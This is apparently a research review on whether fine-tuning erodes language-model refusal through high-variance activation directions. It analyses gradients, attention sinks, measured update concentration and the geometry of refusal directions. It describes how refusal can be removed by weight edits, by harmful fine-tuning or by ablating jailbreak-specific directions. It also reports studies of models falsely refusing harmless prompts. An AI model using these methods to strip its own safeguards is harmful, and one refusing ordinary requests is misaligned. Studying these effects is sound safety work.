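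The same formula limits how much benign fine-tuning can change a matrix's response to the refusal direction r. The relevant part of the gradient is Gr = Σₜ δₜ(aₜ·r), where the sum covers only the fine-tuning data. Benign data contain few or no harmful requests, so activations along r probably vary much less there than in a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts. A researcher who measures variance on such a mixture, rather than on the fine-tuning data, could greatly overestimate how much benign fine-tuning will change the response to r. For the same reason, harmful fine-tuning should act on r more directly than benign fine-tuning does.

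### Matrices that write to the stream

Everything so far applies to matrices that read from the residual stream. When a matrix writes to the stream, the a in δaᵀ is an internal activation of the layer. The stream's directions appear in δ, so the update follows the upstream gradients instead of the stream's activations.

Upstream gradients are also concentrated in a few directions. Ruscio and Thompson found that 50 of the 2,048 directions accounted for 55–59% of the variance in these gradients during supervised fine-tuning of OLMo-2-1B. But the derivation gives no reason to expect activations to vary most in the same directions. This matters for refusal, which Arditi and colleagues removed permanently by editing the matrices that write to the residual stream. Fine-tuning could weaken refusal through the same matrices, and activation variance would not predict this effect.

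### Cancellation between tokens

A direction with large activations can still get no gradient. If two tokens both have a value of 10 along u, and their upstream gradients are equal and opposite, their contributions cancel. The formula for G limits how much gradient can fall outside the leading activation directions, but it doesn't guarantee that most of the gradient falls inside them, because cancellation could shrink the part inside.

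Ruscio and Thompson measured how much individual tokens' contributions to the gradient cancel when summed, comparing the size of the summed gradient with the total size of the contributions in short training runs of Pythia-410M. More than 90% cancelled, and about as much cancelled inside the 50 leading input directions as outside them. Cancellation therefore made the gradient much smaller but left its direction about the same. This evidence covers only the query and key matrices of one small model.

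### Coordinates that are large but constant

The gradient uses activations without subtracting their mean, so its size along a direction depends on the mean squared activation, which equals the variance plus the square of the mean. A coordinate that always equals 50 has a mean square of 2,500, so its gradient can be large even though its variance is zero.

A weight on such a coordinate acts like a bias, a constant that the layer adds to its output. Raising the weight by 0.01 adds 0.5 to the output for every token, whether the request is harmful or not. This shift cannot erase the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but it could push the model below the point at which it refuses, in which case fine-tuning would have overridden refusal without erasing it.

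Key matrices are a partial exception. Attention depends only on differences between a token's scores, so raising them all equally has no effect. Changing a key matrix's weights on an input coordinate that is the same for every token shifts the scores in this way, so those weights get no gradient, at least in a model that doesn't rotate its keys according to position. Most current models do rotate them, so the gradient doesn't cancel exactly.

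Constant coordinates also make gradient studies harder to interpret. *ZO-Act* (2026) found that a single direction held a clear portion of the gradient energy in the query matrices of Llama-3-8B. The direction came from the activation matrix itself, so it may partly reflect a constant offset instead of variance. Subtracting the average made little difference in Ruscio and Thompson's study of Pythia-410M. Over the last part of pretraining, the weight change in the query and key matrices was more concentrated in the leading directions than chance would predict, by a factor of 3.3 with the average subtracted and 3.5 without.

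### What normalisation does to massive activations

In the derivation, a is the normalised vector that the matrix multiplies. The usual normalisation, RMSNorm, divides a token's vector x by rms(x), the square root of the mean of its squared coordinates, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain γᵢ.

If a first token has 4,096 coordinates, one equal to 1,000 and the rest around 1 in size, its rms is 15.7. With all gains equal to 1, dividing by the rms reduces the massive value to 64 and the others to about 0.064. *Steering Video Diffusion Transformers with Massive Activations* (2026) gives the general rule, which applies equally to language models. If the massive value is A and the squares of the other coordinates sum to E, the others end up (1 + A²/E)^(−1/2) times as large as they would in a token without the massive value.

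In the earlier 100-token example, a coordinate that spikes on one token held 71% of the variance. After normalisation makes every token about the same size, it holds about 1%. The learned gains may reduce its share further, because McClendon and colleagues found that large coordinates generally have suppressed gains. But a coordinate that is huge on every token stays dominant, because normalisation shrinks the other coordinates on every token. The gradient should therefore favour dimensions that are large on many tokens rather than those that spike on one.

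The energy of the normalised inputs is still far from evenly spread across directions. At the attention inputs of OLMo-2-1B, Ruscio and Thompson found that the 50 leading directions carried 30–42% of the energy, compared with 2.4% if it were spread evenly. In Pythia-410M the average was 44%. So the inputs are concentrated, as the derivation requires, but in dozens of directions instead of the single one that dominates the unnormalised stream.

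### The gradient that passes back through normalisation

Normalisation also affects the gradient on its way back to earlier layers. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, prove a limit on how much gets through:

‖g_in‖ ≤ (max|γᵢ| / rms(x)) · ‖g_out‖

Here g_out is the gradient at the output of RMSNorm, and g_in is the gradient at its input, the residual stream. The larger a token's vector is, the lower the limit on the gradient that RMSNorm can pass back. For the token in the example, the limit is about one-sixteenth of that for an ordinary token.

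The theorem gives only an upper limit, but McClendon and colleagues found that the actual gradient follows it closely. When they removed large coordinates one at a time from the sink token in a small model, the gradient multiplied by the rms stayed between 0.89 and 0.95. Removing the massive activation changed the rms by only about 5%, because other coordinates were also large. One coordinate can matter much more in a bigger model. In Llama-2-7B, which has 4,096 coordinates, a single value of 2,622 is enough to give a token an rms of 41.

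The theorem's exact formula also shows that almost none of the gradient that passes back lies along x itself, because RMSNorm cancels any change in the overall size of x. A massive token's vector points almost entirely along its outlier coordinates, so the earlier layers that write those values receive very little gradient to change them. This fits the finding of Sun, Chen and colleagues that massive activations mostly keep their size through instruction tuning.

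### Why the first token may still attract updates

The limit applies to gradients passed back to earlier layers, not to the gradient of the matrix that multiplies the normalised token. That matrix's gradient can be very large at an attention sink. An attention head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, which the value matrix computes from the tokens. The gradient for the first token's value vector is Σₜ αₜgₜ, where αₜ is the attention that token t pays to the first token and gₜ is the gradient at the head's output for token t. Many tokens attend to the sink, so its value vector receives gradient from all of them. Chen and colleagues call this a gradient sink.

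In several models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the measured gradient at the normalised attention inputs was typically 10 to 100 times as large at the first token as the average for the next 31 tokens. Most of the excess came through the value matrix and some through the key matrix. The query matrix gets zero gradient at the first token, because that token can attend only to itself.

Chen and colleagues tested whether this pressure produces massive activations by training models with a modification that weakens the gradient through small value vectors, which sinks usually have. The attention sinks remained, but the massive activations shrank considerably. The same happened when the modification changed only the backward pass. This is good evidence that massive activations help damp the gradient at sinks, though only for Llama-style models with up to a billion parameters.

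Gradient sinks could give the first token a disproportionate share of the gradient during fine-tuning, as a rough calculation shows. In a 100-token prompt, the first token supplies 1% of the energy of the normalised activations. If the upstream gradient at the value matrix is 10 times larger for this token than for each of the others, and the tokens' contributions are otherwise unrelated, the first token supplies about half of the energy of the value matrix's gradient. This is because it contributes 100 times as much energy as each of the 99 other tokens. Nearly all of the first token's share lies along the massive coordinates.

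Massive activations may therefore still attract updates to the value matrix despite normalisation. But the first token comes before the request, so an update driven by its activations changes what the sink contributes to later tokens in much the same way for harmful and harmless prompts. This could weaken refusal, but it gives no reason to expect refusal to fail before other behaviours.

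## Where measured fine-tuning updates go

Ruscio and Thompson measured the directions of real fine-tuning updates by subtracting the weights of public base models from the weights of versions trained to follow instructions. They made 14 comparisons, using seven base models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. Some of the trained versions came from supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which teaches a model to imitate example answers, and others from DPO or ORPO, which train a model on pairs of better and worse answers.

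### The main measurement

At each layer, Ruscio and Thompson ran the base model on Wikipedia text, recorded the normalised activations that enter the layer, and found the 50 directions along which these vary most. They then computed what share of the update's energy lies in those directions, and divided it by the share that a randomly oriented update would have there:

f = ‖ΔW Π‖² / ‖ΔW‖²

RSF = f / (k/d)

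Here ΔW is the update to a matrix that reads from the residual stream, k is the number of leading directions (50), and d is the number of coordinates in the stream. Multiplying by Π keeps only the part of the update that responds to the leading directions. For a matrix that writes to the stream, Π goes on the left, which keeps the part that writes along them. Ruscio and Thompson call the result the relative subspace fraction (RSF), which would be 1 by chance.

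The table's last column converts the average results into shares of the update's energy for a model with 4,096 coordinates, such as Llama-3-8B.

| Matrices | Average RSF | Share of update energy |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key (read) | 2.08 | 2.5% |
| Value and MLP input (read) | 1.36 | 1.7% |
| Attention output and MLP output (write) | 1.28 | 1.6% |
| Random update | 1.00 | 1.2% |

The query and key matrices had above-chance RSF values in all 14 comparisons, ranging from 1.22 to 3.14. But with 4,096 coordinates, even an RSF of 3.14 means only 3.8% of the update lies in the leading directions.

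RSF values depend heavily on how a model was trained. Three fine-tuned versions of Mistral-7B had RSFs of 2.59 (SFT), 3.14 (DPO) and 1.22 (ORPO). These versions came from separate developers and differ in much more than the training method, so the values can't be used to rank the methods. They do show that a model's activations alone don't determine how concentrated its updates will be.

The RSF also depends on the text used to find the leading directions. For the chat version of Llama-3-8B, it was 3.36 with Wikipedia text and 4.21 with OASST1, a collection of conversations with assistants. The hypothesis is about chat prompts, so the Wikipedia figures probably understate the concentration somewhat. Finding the directions in the fine-tuned model instead of the base model changed the result by less than 0.07 in the two models where Ruscio and Thompson tried it.

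Value matrices receive unusually large gradients at attention sinks. If half of a value matrix's update lay in the 50 leading directions, its RSF would be about 41, but the measured values ranged from 1.12 to 2.07. This is evidence against updates concentrating strongly in the directions of massive activations, although normalisation may shrink a massive direction so much that it drops out of the top 50.

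### What the optimiser does to the gradient

Developers of public models rarely release the gradients, so Ruscio and Thompson ran their own training on Pythia-410M to study why the concentration is so much weaker than the gradient formula suggests. After 64 steps of SFT, they continued training the model in three separate ways for 128 steps each: ordinary next-token training on Wikipedia text, more SFT, and DPO. They used Adam throughout and repeated everything with three random seeds.

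The table gives the average RSF in the query and key matrices. The last row adds up the steps that plain gradient descent would have taken at each point along Adam's path.

| | Wikipedia text | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 10.0 | 7.6 | 7.6 |
| Single Adam step | 5.9 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Total weight change | 6.7 | 3.0 | 3.1 |
| Sum of plain gradient steps | 10.8 | 7.4 | 7.6 |

Pythia-410M has 1,024 coordinates, so 50 directions make up 4.9% of the space. During SFT, the raw gradient had about 37% of its energy in those directions, and the Adam step had about 15%. Adam therefore removed more than half of the concentration. Cancellation between tokens can't explain the drop, because the raw gradient already includes that cancellation.

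The figures in the Wikipedia column are probably too high, because Ruscio and Thompson also used Wikipedia text to find the leading directions. In the DPO runs, the model barely learned the preferences it was trained on, since the gap between better and worse answers widened for only about half of the test pairs. But the gradient was concentrated in all three cases, which suggests that the concentration doesn't depend on what the training is meant to teach.

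### Less energy than the variance would predict

RSF compares an update with chance. A stricter test of the hypothesis compares a direction's share of the update energy with its share of the activation variance. Ruscio and Thompson divide the first share by the second and call the result the allocation ratio, which equals 1 if updates are exactly proportional to variance. They computed it for the query and key matrices of six fine-tuned models, at one layer about two thirds of the way through each.

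| Model | Variance in the top 50 directions | Update energy in the same directions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, SFT | 47.7% | 2.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, DPO | 47.7% | 4.0% |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | 44.2% | 3.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, SFT | 61.0% | 3.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, SFT | 42.7% | 2.4% |
| Mistral-7B, SFT | 46.9% | 1.6% |

As a group, the leading directions received 12 to 29 times less update energy than their share of the variance. When Ruscio and Thompson averaged the 50 ratios with equal weight, the shortfall was only 6- to 19-fold. The group figure gives more weight to the directions with the most variance, so those directions must tend to have the largest shortfalls.

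In the Pythia runs, where the raw gradient followed the variance fairly closely, the Adam step lowered the allocation ratio to 0.64 on Wikipedia text and 0.31 on chat data. Ruscio and Thompson think the much lower ratios in released models come from the same effect building up over longer training, but they did not track it that far. Long training could also lower the ratio without Adam, because high-variance directions learn faster but don't change more in total, so the other directions eventually catch up.

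Hameed, Tam and colleagues (2026), in *Model Merging via Data-Free Covariance Estimation*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. They propose that the matrix ΔWᵀΔW, which describes how an update's energy is spread over input directions, is approximately proportional to the matrix of average squared activations. If this were exactly true, the allocation ratio would be about 1. They used this idea to merge several fine-tuned models without the training data. On the language model T5-Large, the merged model reached 79.8% accuracy, compared with 74.7% for the next best data-free method.

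Both groups agree that updates favour directions with larger activations, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. Hameed and colleagues derived the proportionality for plain gradient descent and checked its error terms on an image model. Their merging method could also work well if updates merely favour those directions, even if the proportions are far off.

### The second premise

The measurements only partly support the second premise. Updates to the query and key matrices favour the leading directions but do not lie mostly in them, since at least 96% of the energy is elsewhere in the six models above. The concentration also depends on the optimiser, so it partly reflects Adam rather than the model's activations. Updates favour the leading directions even less in the matrices that write to the residual stream, which Arditi and colleagues could edit to remove refusal permanently.

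However, as in the earlier two-input example, a small share of the energy can have a large effect if it lies along high-variance directions. If the energy of the Llama-3-8B update is spread evenly within the top 50 directions and evenly within the rest, the top 50 hold 3.1% of it but cause about 67% of the variation in how the matrix's output changes. The Mistral figures give about 54%. These estimates are rough, but they mean the hypothesis could still be true in a different form. Fine-tuning might disturb a layer's queries and keys mainly through high-variance directions, even though it changes the weights mostly elsewhere.

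*On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) also gives evidence that energy is a poor guide to effect. It examines models trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Most of the improvement in reasoning came from the strongest component of each update, although that component did not hold most of the energy.

*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) measured how much fine-tuning updates change a model's next-token predictions, relative to random updates of the same size. SFT updates to Olmo-3-7B had about five times the effect of random ones, while DPO updates had between 378 times (Zephyr-7B) and 22,570 times (Tülu-3-8B) the effect. The DPO updates were also hundreds of times smaller than the SFT updates, and in Shiromani's own SFT and DPO runs with standard losses, the effect per unit of change fell as the weights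 moved further. Two updates with the same share of energy in outlier directions could therefore have very different effects on refusal.

A model can also learn a task without updates to its query and key matrices. Ruscio and Thompson trained LoRA adapters on one group of matrices at a time, with the same number of trainable parameters for each group. Adapters on the writing matrices alone achieved 98% of the improvement in loss from adapting all the matrices, and adapters on the query and key matrices alone achieved 83%. A developer could thus change where updates go by default and lose little of the improvement. In *Direction or Magnitude?* (2026), adapters fixed in the leading directions did slightly better than adapters fixed in random ones, which hints that the leading directions are still useful.

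### What the comparisons leave out

Ruscio and Thompson did not measure refusal. Their 14 comparisons mostly cover the training that turned a base model into a chat model, which is when it would have learned to refuse. The hypothesis is about later fine-tuning of the chat model on harmless or harmful data.

Two of their results come closer to that situation because they isolate a later stage of training. In OLMo-2-7B, the change from the SFT version to the DPO version had an RSF of 2.67 in the query and key matrices, compared with 1.71 for the change from the base model to the SFT version. In Tulu-3-8B, the two values were about the same, at 2.08 and 2.17. The preference for leading directions also appeared late in Pythia's pretraining and in models trained to compare texts instead of generating them. This preference would probably persist when someone fine-tunes a chat model on Alpaca, but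 a short run with 100 examples might have a quite different RSF.

The 14 comparisons provide less evidence than 14 independent ones would, because several share a base model and the two from Tulu are nearly identical. The gradient measurements come from one small model, with three layers sampled over 128 steps. The leading directions come from ordinary text, not from the formatting tokens after a user's request, where Arditi and colleagues looked for refusal.

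### Earlier evidence from outlier coordinates

The idea that fine-tuning makes special use of outliers is older than these measurements. In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) defined an outlier dimension as a coordinate with at least five times the average variance. They fine-tuned eight small models on five yes-or-no language tasks, such as deciding whether a sentence contains the answer to a question. Four of the models were encoders, which produce representations of text (BERT, ALBERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa), and the other four were text generators (GPT-2 and three Pythia models).

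Outlier dimensions often remained outliers after fine-tuning. GPT-2's top three stayed the same, and some dimensions in GPT-2 and RoBERTa were outliers for every task and random seed. The Pythia models were less consistent. In the two smallest, no dimension was an outlier in more than 70% of runs.

Rudman and colleagues then tried to do each task using only the coordinate with the highest variance in the fine-tuned model. They chose a cutoff and answered yes on one side of it and no on the other. GPT-2's average accuracy fell only from 81.9% to 79.7%, while BERT's fell from 83.6% to 69.4%. Pythia-410M scored 91.4% either way on the question-answering task, but on a task about whether one sentence implies another, it fell from 71.9% to 47.7%, no better than guessing.

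This is some of the most favourable evidence for the hypothesis because it suggests that fine-tuning can store a new skill in an outlier dimension. If refusal were stored there too, the new skill might overwrite it. But the experiment measured activations after training, and learning a yes-or-no task adds variance to whichever coordinates separate the two answers, so the high variance could be a result of storing the task there rather than the reason it was stored there. In BERT, the coordinate with the fifth-highest variance did the question-answering task almost as well as the whole model, while the one with the highest variance did much worse. The experiment also didn't check whether any earlier skill was lost.

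### Principal weights are something else

A well-known 2025 result appears to show that some kinds of training concentrate on a model's main directions and others avoid them. *The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains on automatically checked answers. It measured changes to "principal weights", the entries of a weight matrix that are largest when the matrix is rebuilt from only its few strongest components. RLVR changed these weights less often than chance would predict, while SFT concentrated on them and distorted the matrix's strongest components much more. Versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with DPO and a related method, SimPO, behaved like the RLVR models.

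Principal weights depend only on the matrix, but principal activation directions depend on the data that flow into it, so a matrix may strongly amplify a direction that activations rarely use. In OLMo-2, Ruscio and Thompson found that the SFT update to the query and key matrices was 8.63 times as concentrated as chance in the strongest directions of the original weights, but only 2.01 times in the leading activation directions. DPO updates can therefore avoid principal weights and still favour high-variance activations, so Zhu and colleagues' finding neither supports nor refutes the second premise.

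Rounding also complicates their result. Developers usually store weights in bf16, a 16-bit format in which the gaps between neighbouring values grow with the size of the number. A small change to a large weight can therefore vanish in rounding, and principal weights are often large. Zhu and colleagues argue that rounding only exaggerates a real tendency for updates to avoid principal weights. When they rotated some layers without changing the model's behaviour, the updates in those layers landed in different places. But a rotation also changes which weights are large, so rounding could produce the same outcome. Their training experiment is better evidence. The model learned slowest when RLVR could change only the principal weights, while training only the non-principal and small weights, about 70% of the total, closely matched full training.

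This avoidance of the strongest weight directions may not carry over to adapters. *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025) reports that adapters started in the weakest directions soon drifted to the strongest ones.

One study of RLVR does use activation directions. *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026) trains vectors that are added to a model's activations instead of changing its weights. Only 1–2% of these vectors' energy lay in the top 10% of principal directions, compared with the 10% expected by chance. This is the opposite of what the hypothesis would suggest. However, a fixed vector pushes every activation the same way. If a task needs a push one way along some direction for half the prompts and the opposite way for the other half, the best fixed vector has no component along that direction, however important it is. A weight update can change activations differently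 for each prompt, so this result may not apply to weight updates.

### Comparing updates with noise

Many studies report an update's rank, roughly the number of independent directions it uses, but not where those directions point. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* shows that rank can make an update look more evenly spread than it is. In an SFT update to Qwen2.5-0.5B, 97% of the possible directions had at least 1% of the strongest direction's strength, compared with 99.6% for random noise. But the update's stable rank, which is the total energy divided by the energy of the strongest direction, was 4.5 times lower than that of noise. The strongest direction held 4.2% of the energy in the update and 0.6% in noise. The update therefore had a few strong directions and many weak ones.

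The same pattern appeared in 13 pairs of released models, and it depended little on learning to be a good assistant. Training on Wikipedia or code produced similarly shaped updates, as did DPO on data in which random swaps had removed any real preference. The most concentrated updates came from Wikipedia text with its words in random order. A concentrated update after harmful fine-tuning therefore does not show that the training targeted refusal. Researchers would need to compare the update with one from harmless data and check separately whether the strong directions overlap with the outlier dimensions.

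Rounding can distort these measurements as well. In the same study's first round of training, which stored weights in bf16, 77–98% of the weights never changed. Shiromani found that training with bf16 weights can also create a false pattern in which the largest changes fall on the weights that most affect the model's predictions. A test of the outlier hypothesis should keep the weights in 32-bit precision. Otherwise, researchers may mistake a rounding effect for a tendency of training to change certain weights more than others.

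Finally, an update can do great damage without favouring any direction. *Rank Measures* added random noise to Qwen3-0.6B's base model, equal in size to the model's real post-training update. The base model's accuracy on grade-school mathematics problems fell from 59.5% to between 4% and 5%. The real update turned the same base model into a chat model that scored 64.5%.

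## Whether refusal and other safety features sit in outlier directions

Fine-tuning updates are only slightly biased towards a model's leading directions, but refusal could still be unusually vulnerable to fine-tuning if it lies in those directions. The third premise is that it does, and the evidence is mostly against this. In four open chat models, the refusal direction is spread across thousands of ordinary coordinates. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the leading principal directions of the activations did not predict refusal. In at least one model, however, a few coordinates may account for a quarter of the refusal direction, and they could be outlier dimensions.

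### Two measures of overlap

Let r be the refusal direction, scaled to length 1. The first measure is the share of its squared length that falls on outlier coordinates:

S = Σ rᵢ², summed over the outlier coordinates

By chance, S would equal the number of outlier coordinates divided by the number of all coordinates. The second measure compares the variance along r with the variance along the average direction:

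V = rᵀΣr / (tr(Σ)/d)

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations, tr(Σ) is their total variance and d is the number of coordinates.

The two measures can disagree completely. Suppose a model has 1,000 coordinates, and the first two are outliers that almost always rise and fall together. The variance is 1,000 along the direction in which both rise and 1 along every perpendicular direction, so the average variance is about 2.

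| Direction | S | V |
|---|---|---|
| Both outliers rise together | 100% | 500 |
| One outlier rises while the other falls | 100% | 0.5 |
| 1% of the squared length on the first direction, 99% on ordinary coordinates | 1% | 5.5 |
| Random direction | 0.2% | 1 on average |

The second direction lies entirely on outlier coordinates and the third lies almost entirely outside them, but the activations vary 11 times less along the second than along the third.

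V is more relevant to the hypothesis, because the gradient depends on how far the training activations extend along r. But V compares r with the average direction, which is misleading when one direction has most of the variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, with the first token included, one direction has about 97% of the variance, and the remaining directions have an average V of about 0.03. A refusal direction with ten times their average variance would still have a V of only 0.3. Excluding the first token reduces this problem, as does ranking r against other individual directions by variance.

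### How a difference of means picks up outliers by accident

The refusal direction is the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts, so it contains sampling error. With n prompts of each kind, the error in a coordinate with standard deviation σ is about σ√(2/n), so outlier coordinates with a large σ have large errors.

Suppose a model has 4,096 coordinates. All but one have a standard deviation of 1 and a real difference of 0.2 between harmful and harmless prompts. The last is an outlier with a standard deviation of 100 and no real difference. With 100 prompts per group, the outlier would typically account for about 45% of the direction's squared length, but with 10,000 per group it would account for about 1%. Researchers can estimate this sampling error by shuffling the "harmful" and "harmless" labels and computing the direction again.

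Using more prompts doesn't help if the harmful and harmless prompts also differ in some other way, such as length. In *Embracing Anisotropy*, Roh, Cho and Kim (2026) examined coordinate 334 of Gemma-2-2B on a biology question. Its value, averaged over layers, was 2,048 on the start token and at most 324 on every other token. If activations are averaged over all of a prompt's tokens, the start token alone adds about 205 to this coordinate's average in a 10-token prompt and 102 in a 20-token prompt. If the harmful prompts were shorter, they would then seem to differ from the harmless ones along this coordinate. Excluding the start token from the average removes this error.

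The topic of the prompts can have a similar effect. Coordinate 334 also reached 130 to 147 on words related to the question's subject, such as "biology" and "Krebs". Harmful and harmless prompts are often about different subjects, so this coordinate could appear in the refusal direction even if it plays no role in refusal. Like Arditi and colleagues, *COSMIC* (2025) reads activations at the formatting tokens after the request, partly because these tokens carry less of the prompt's content. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) reports that a difference of means can even point away from the intended behaviour when some feature of the prompts happens to correlate with the opposite behaviour.

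Subtracting an average from every activation, called centring, does not change the difference of means, because the same vector cancels from both groups. Centring matters when a researcher measures how far individual activations lie along r. A large constant coordinate adds nothing to the difference of means, but it can dominate those measurements if r has even a small component along that coordinate.

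*Refusal Steering* (2025) uses another correction, which gives less weight to directions along which prompts in the same group vary widely. This may give a cleaner direction for controlling refusal, but it would also lower S and V by design, so it is a poor way to test whether refusal lies in high-variance directions.

### Controlling for the chat template

Comparing a base model with its chat version introduces another error. Researchers usually run the chat model with its chat template, the markers that separate the user's message from the reply, but give the base model plain text. The difference in activations then includes the effect of the markers.

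*Measuring Alignment-Induced Activation Shifts Correctly* (Nakamura, 2026) measured this effect in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using 200 harmful requests and 200 harmless questions. Capturing 95% of the squared size of the change on harmful requests took 34 to 46 directions with mismatched formats, but only 12 to 17 when both versions used the template.

The strongest direction of this corrected change still did not resemble the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity between 0.18 and 0.39. Nakamura then subtracted the average change on harmless questions, and the similarity rose to 0.50 in Qwen, 0.77 in Llama and 0.86 in Gemma. So harmful and harmless prompts shared the largest change from post-training, and the refusal direction stood out only after subtracting that shared change.

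Even the figure of 12 to 17 directions is low in large part because of a constant shift. After Nakamura subtracted the average change on the harmful requests themselves, it took 76 to 80 directions to capture 95% of what remained. Distinctions unrelated to safety, such as English versus French, also took few directions, only about two to three times as many as the corrected change on harmful requests.

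### High variance does not mean a large effect

Nakamura also removed the three strongest directions of the change from the chat models' activations. This reduced the refusal rate from 99% to 0% in Gemma, from 96% to 54% in Qwen and from 97% to 80% in Llama. Removing three random directions left it at 94% or higher in every model.

In Llama, however, a direction's rank did not predict its effect. Refusal fell to 84% after removing only the first direction, but was 99% after removing only the second and 94% after removing only the third, fourth or fifth. A safety feature that lies in a high-variance direction may therefore have little influence on refusal.

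*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* gives further evidence that a direction's variance differs from its influence on the model's output. It looks for "sharp" directions, along which the effect of a push on the output changes most abruptly. In a Qwen model, these were distinct from the directions of highest variance on Wikipedia text. The sharp directions accounted for only 0.44% of the refusal direction's energy in Qwen and 1.30% in Llama. Yet pushing activations along the sharp part of a steering vector made the models refuse 95–97% of safe prompts. Fine-tuning could disturb refusal through directions that neither S nor V would identify.

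### How the refusal direction spreads over coordinates

*Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to measuring S. It computes the refusal direction in four chat models at the last token before the reply. In each model, the direction's entries roughly follow a bell curve centred near zero, with between one outlier (Phi-4-Mini) and eight (Qwen3-4B). These outliers are unusually large entries of the refusal direction, which are not necessarily outlier dimensions of the activations.

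Between 51% and 54% of the coordinates held 95% of the refusal direction's squared length. Siu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that refusal relies more on some coordinates than others. But for a vector with random bell-curve entries, the figure would be about 55%, so the refusal direction is only slightly more concentrated than a random one. They also found that a randomly rotated refusal direction had almost no effect on refusal. This is weak support for their interpretation, because a randomly rotated direction is just a random direction, and there is no reason to expect one to control refusal.

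A few coordinates could still be important despite the small gap between these figures and 55%. If all the other entries follow a bell curve exactly, the large ones account for about 25% of the squared length in Gemma-2-2B, 14% in Qwen3-4B and 7% in the other two models. These estimates are rough, since small departures from a bell curve would change them. But Gemma's figure is striking because that model has a single large positive outlier, and a typical coordinate would account for about 0.04%.

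Roh and colleagues found that coordinate 334 is very large in the same model, which makes it an obvious candidate, but neither group checked whether the two coordinates are the same. If they are, it would still be unclear whether the coordinate helps the model refuse or merely reflects the subject of the prompts.

Siu and colleagues also found that, on harmful prompts, different layers wrote their largest values to different coordinates, and these did not tend to be the coordinates where the refusal direction is largest. This is some evidence that refusal is not concentrated in a few coordinates to which every layer writes strongly.

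### What safety training adds

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) studied what safety training changes, rather than locating refusal in a finished model. In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, they used small transformers trained on artificial instructions, and repeated parts of the analysis on Llama 2 and Llama 3. They examined W, the first matrix of the MLP layers, and ΔW, the change safety training made to it.

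The outputs of ΔW lay mostly in the null space of Wᵀ, which contains the output directions that W cannot produce. ΔW also responded much more strongly to unsafe prompts than to safe ones. Safety training therefore added a new response that safe prompts rarely triggered.

This is a null space of the earlier weights, not of the earlier activations. The matrix's outputs also stay inside the MLP layer and do not go directly into the residual stream. The finding therefore does not show that refusal lies outside the high-variance directions in the stream.

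Jain and colleagues also found that safety training can create its own dominant direction. After training, one direction accounted for nearly 62% of the variance among unsafe prompts, compared with 12% among safe ones. But benign fine-tuning data contain few unsafe prompts, so they would mostly lack this variance.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, later studied the residual stream itself. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to refuse a range of jailbreaks, which lowered the average harmfulness score of its replies from 0.65 to 0.05. They then fitted a linear map from the activations before this training to the activations after it, and found the directions in which the map made the largest changes.

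Pan and colleagues found that one dominant direction in the later layers predicted whether the model would refuse. Smaller directions responded to features of particular jailbreaks, such as fictional framing and role-playing. When they removed one of the smaller directions, the model stopped refusing one family of jailbreaks but still refused the others. This fits part of the hypothesis, since safety behaviours that depend on different directions could fail separately.

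However, "dominant" here describes how safety training changed the activations, not their overall variance. Pan and colleagues also tested the leading components of the activations themselves, and even the best of these failed to predict refusal. This is the most direct evidence against the third premise, but it comes from one model, which already refused many plainly harmful requests before the extra training.

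### Repetitive refusals and false alarms

*Residual Stream Analysis of Overfitting And Structural Disruptions* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) provides more favourable evidence, suggesting that safety data can concentrate variance in a few directions. The refusals in such data are repetitive. In one safety dataset, only 4.8% of two-word sequences were distinct, compared with 20.5% in general instruction data.

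Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on mixtures with different shares of safety examples. They tested the resulting models on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to "smash" an exam. The false refusal rate rose from 63% to 84% as the share of safety data rose from 0% to 40%, and reached 97% with safety data alone.

They attribute the rise to variance collecting in a few components of the residual stream. To test this, they added a training penalty on this concentration. False refusals fell by more than 35 percentage points, while the model still rejected 98% of unsafe prompts. This supports a link between concentrated variance and over-refusal, although the penalty could also have reduced false refusals in other ways.

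The measurements behind the explanation are weaker. The score they report alongside the false refusals measures how far one principal component turns away from a reference direction, not how much variance it explains. They also pooled activations from every layer before finding the components, so the leading components largely capture how the residual stream changes with depth rather than differences between prompts.

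*Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) compares refusals of harmful requests with mistaken refusals of harmless ones. The leading component explained more of the variance among the harmful requests, while the mistaken refusals needed substantially more components to reach 80% of the variance. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern, in which gradients from harmful examples add up along a few directions. Both results concern variation within a special set of prompts, so a direction that dominates there may be minor in ordinary text.

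### Directions that safety shares with everything else

If a model used separate directions for safety, developers could protect those directions during later fine-tuning. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues looked for such directions in five Llama and Qwen models and found none (*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, 2025).

They started with the strongest directions of the weight change that turned each base model into a chat model. They then fine-tuned the chat models on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions. This part preserved more of both the gain in mathematics and the increase in harmfulness than a random part of equal energy did. When they removed these directions from an update trained on a mixture of the two, mathematical accuracy and harmfulness fell together.

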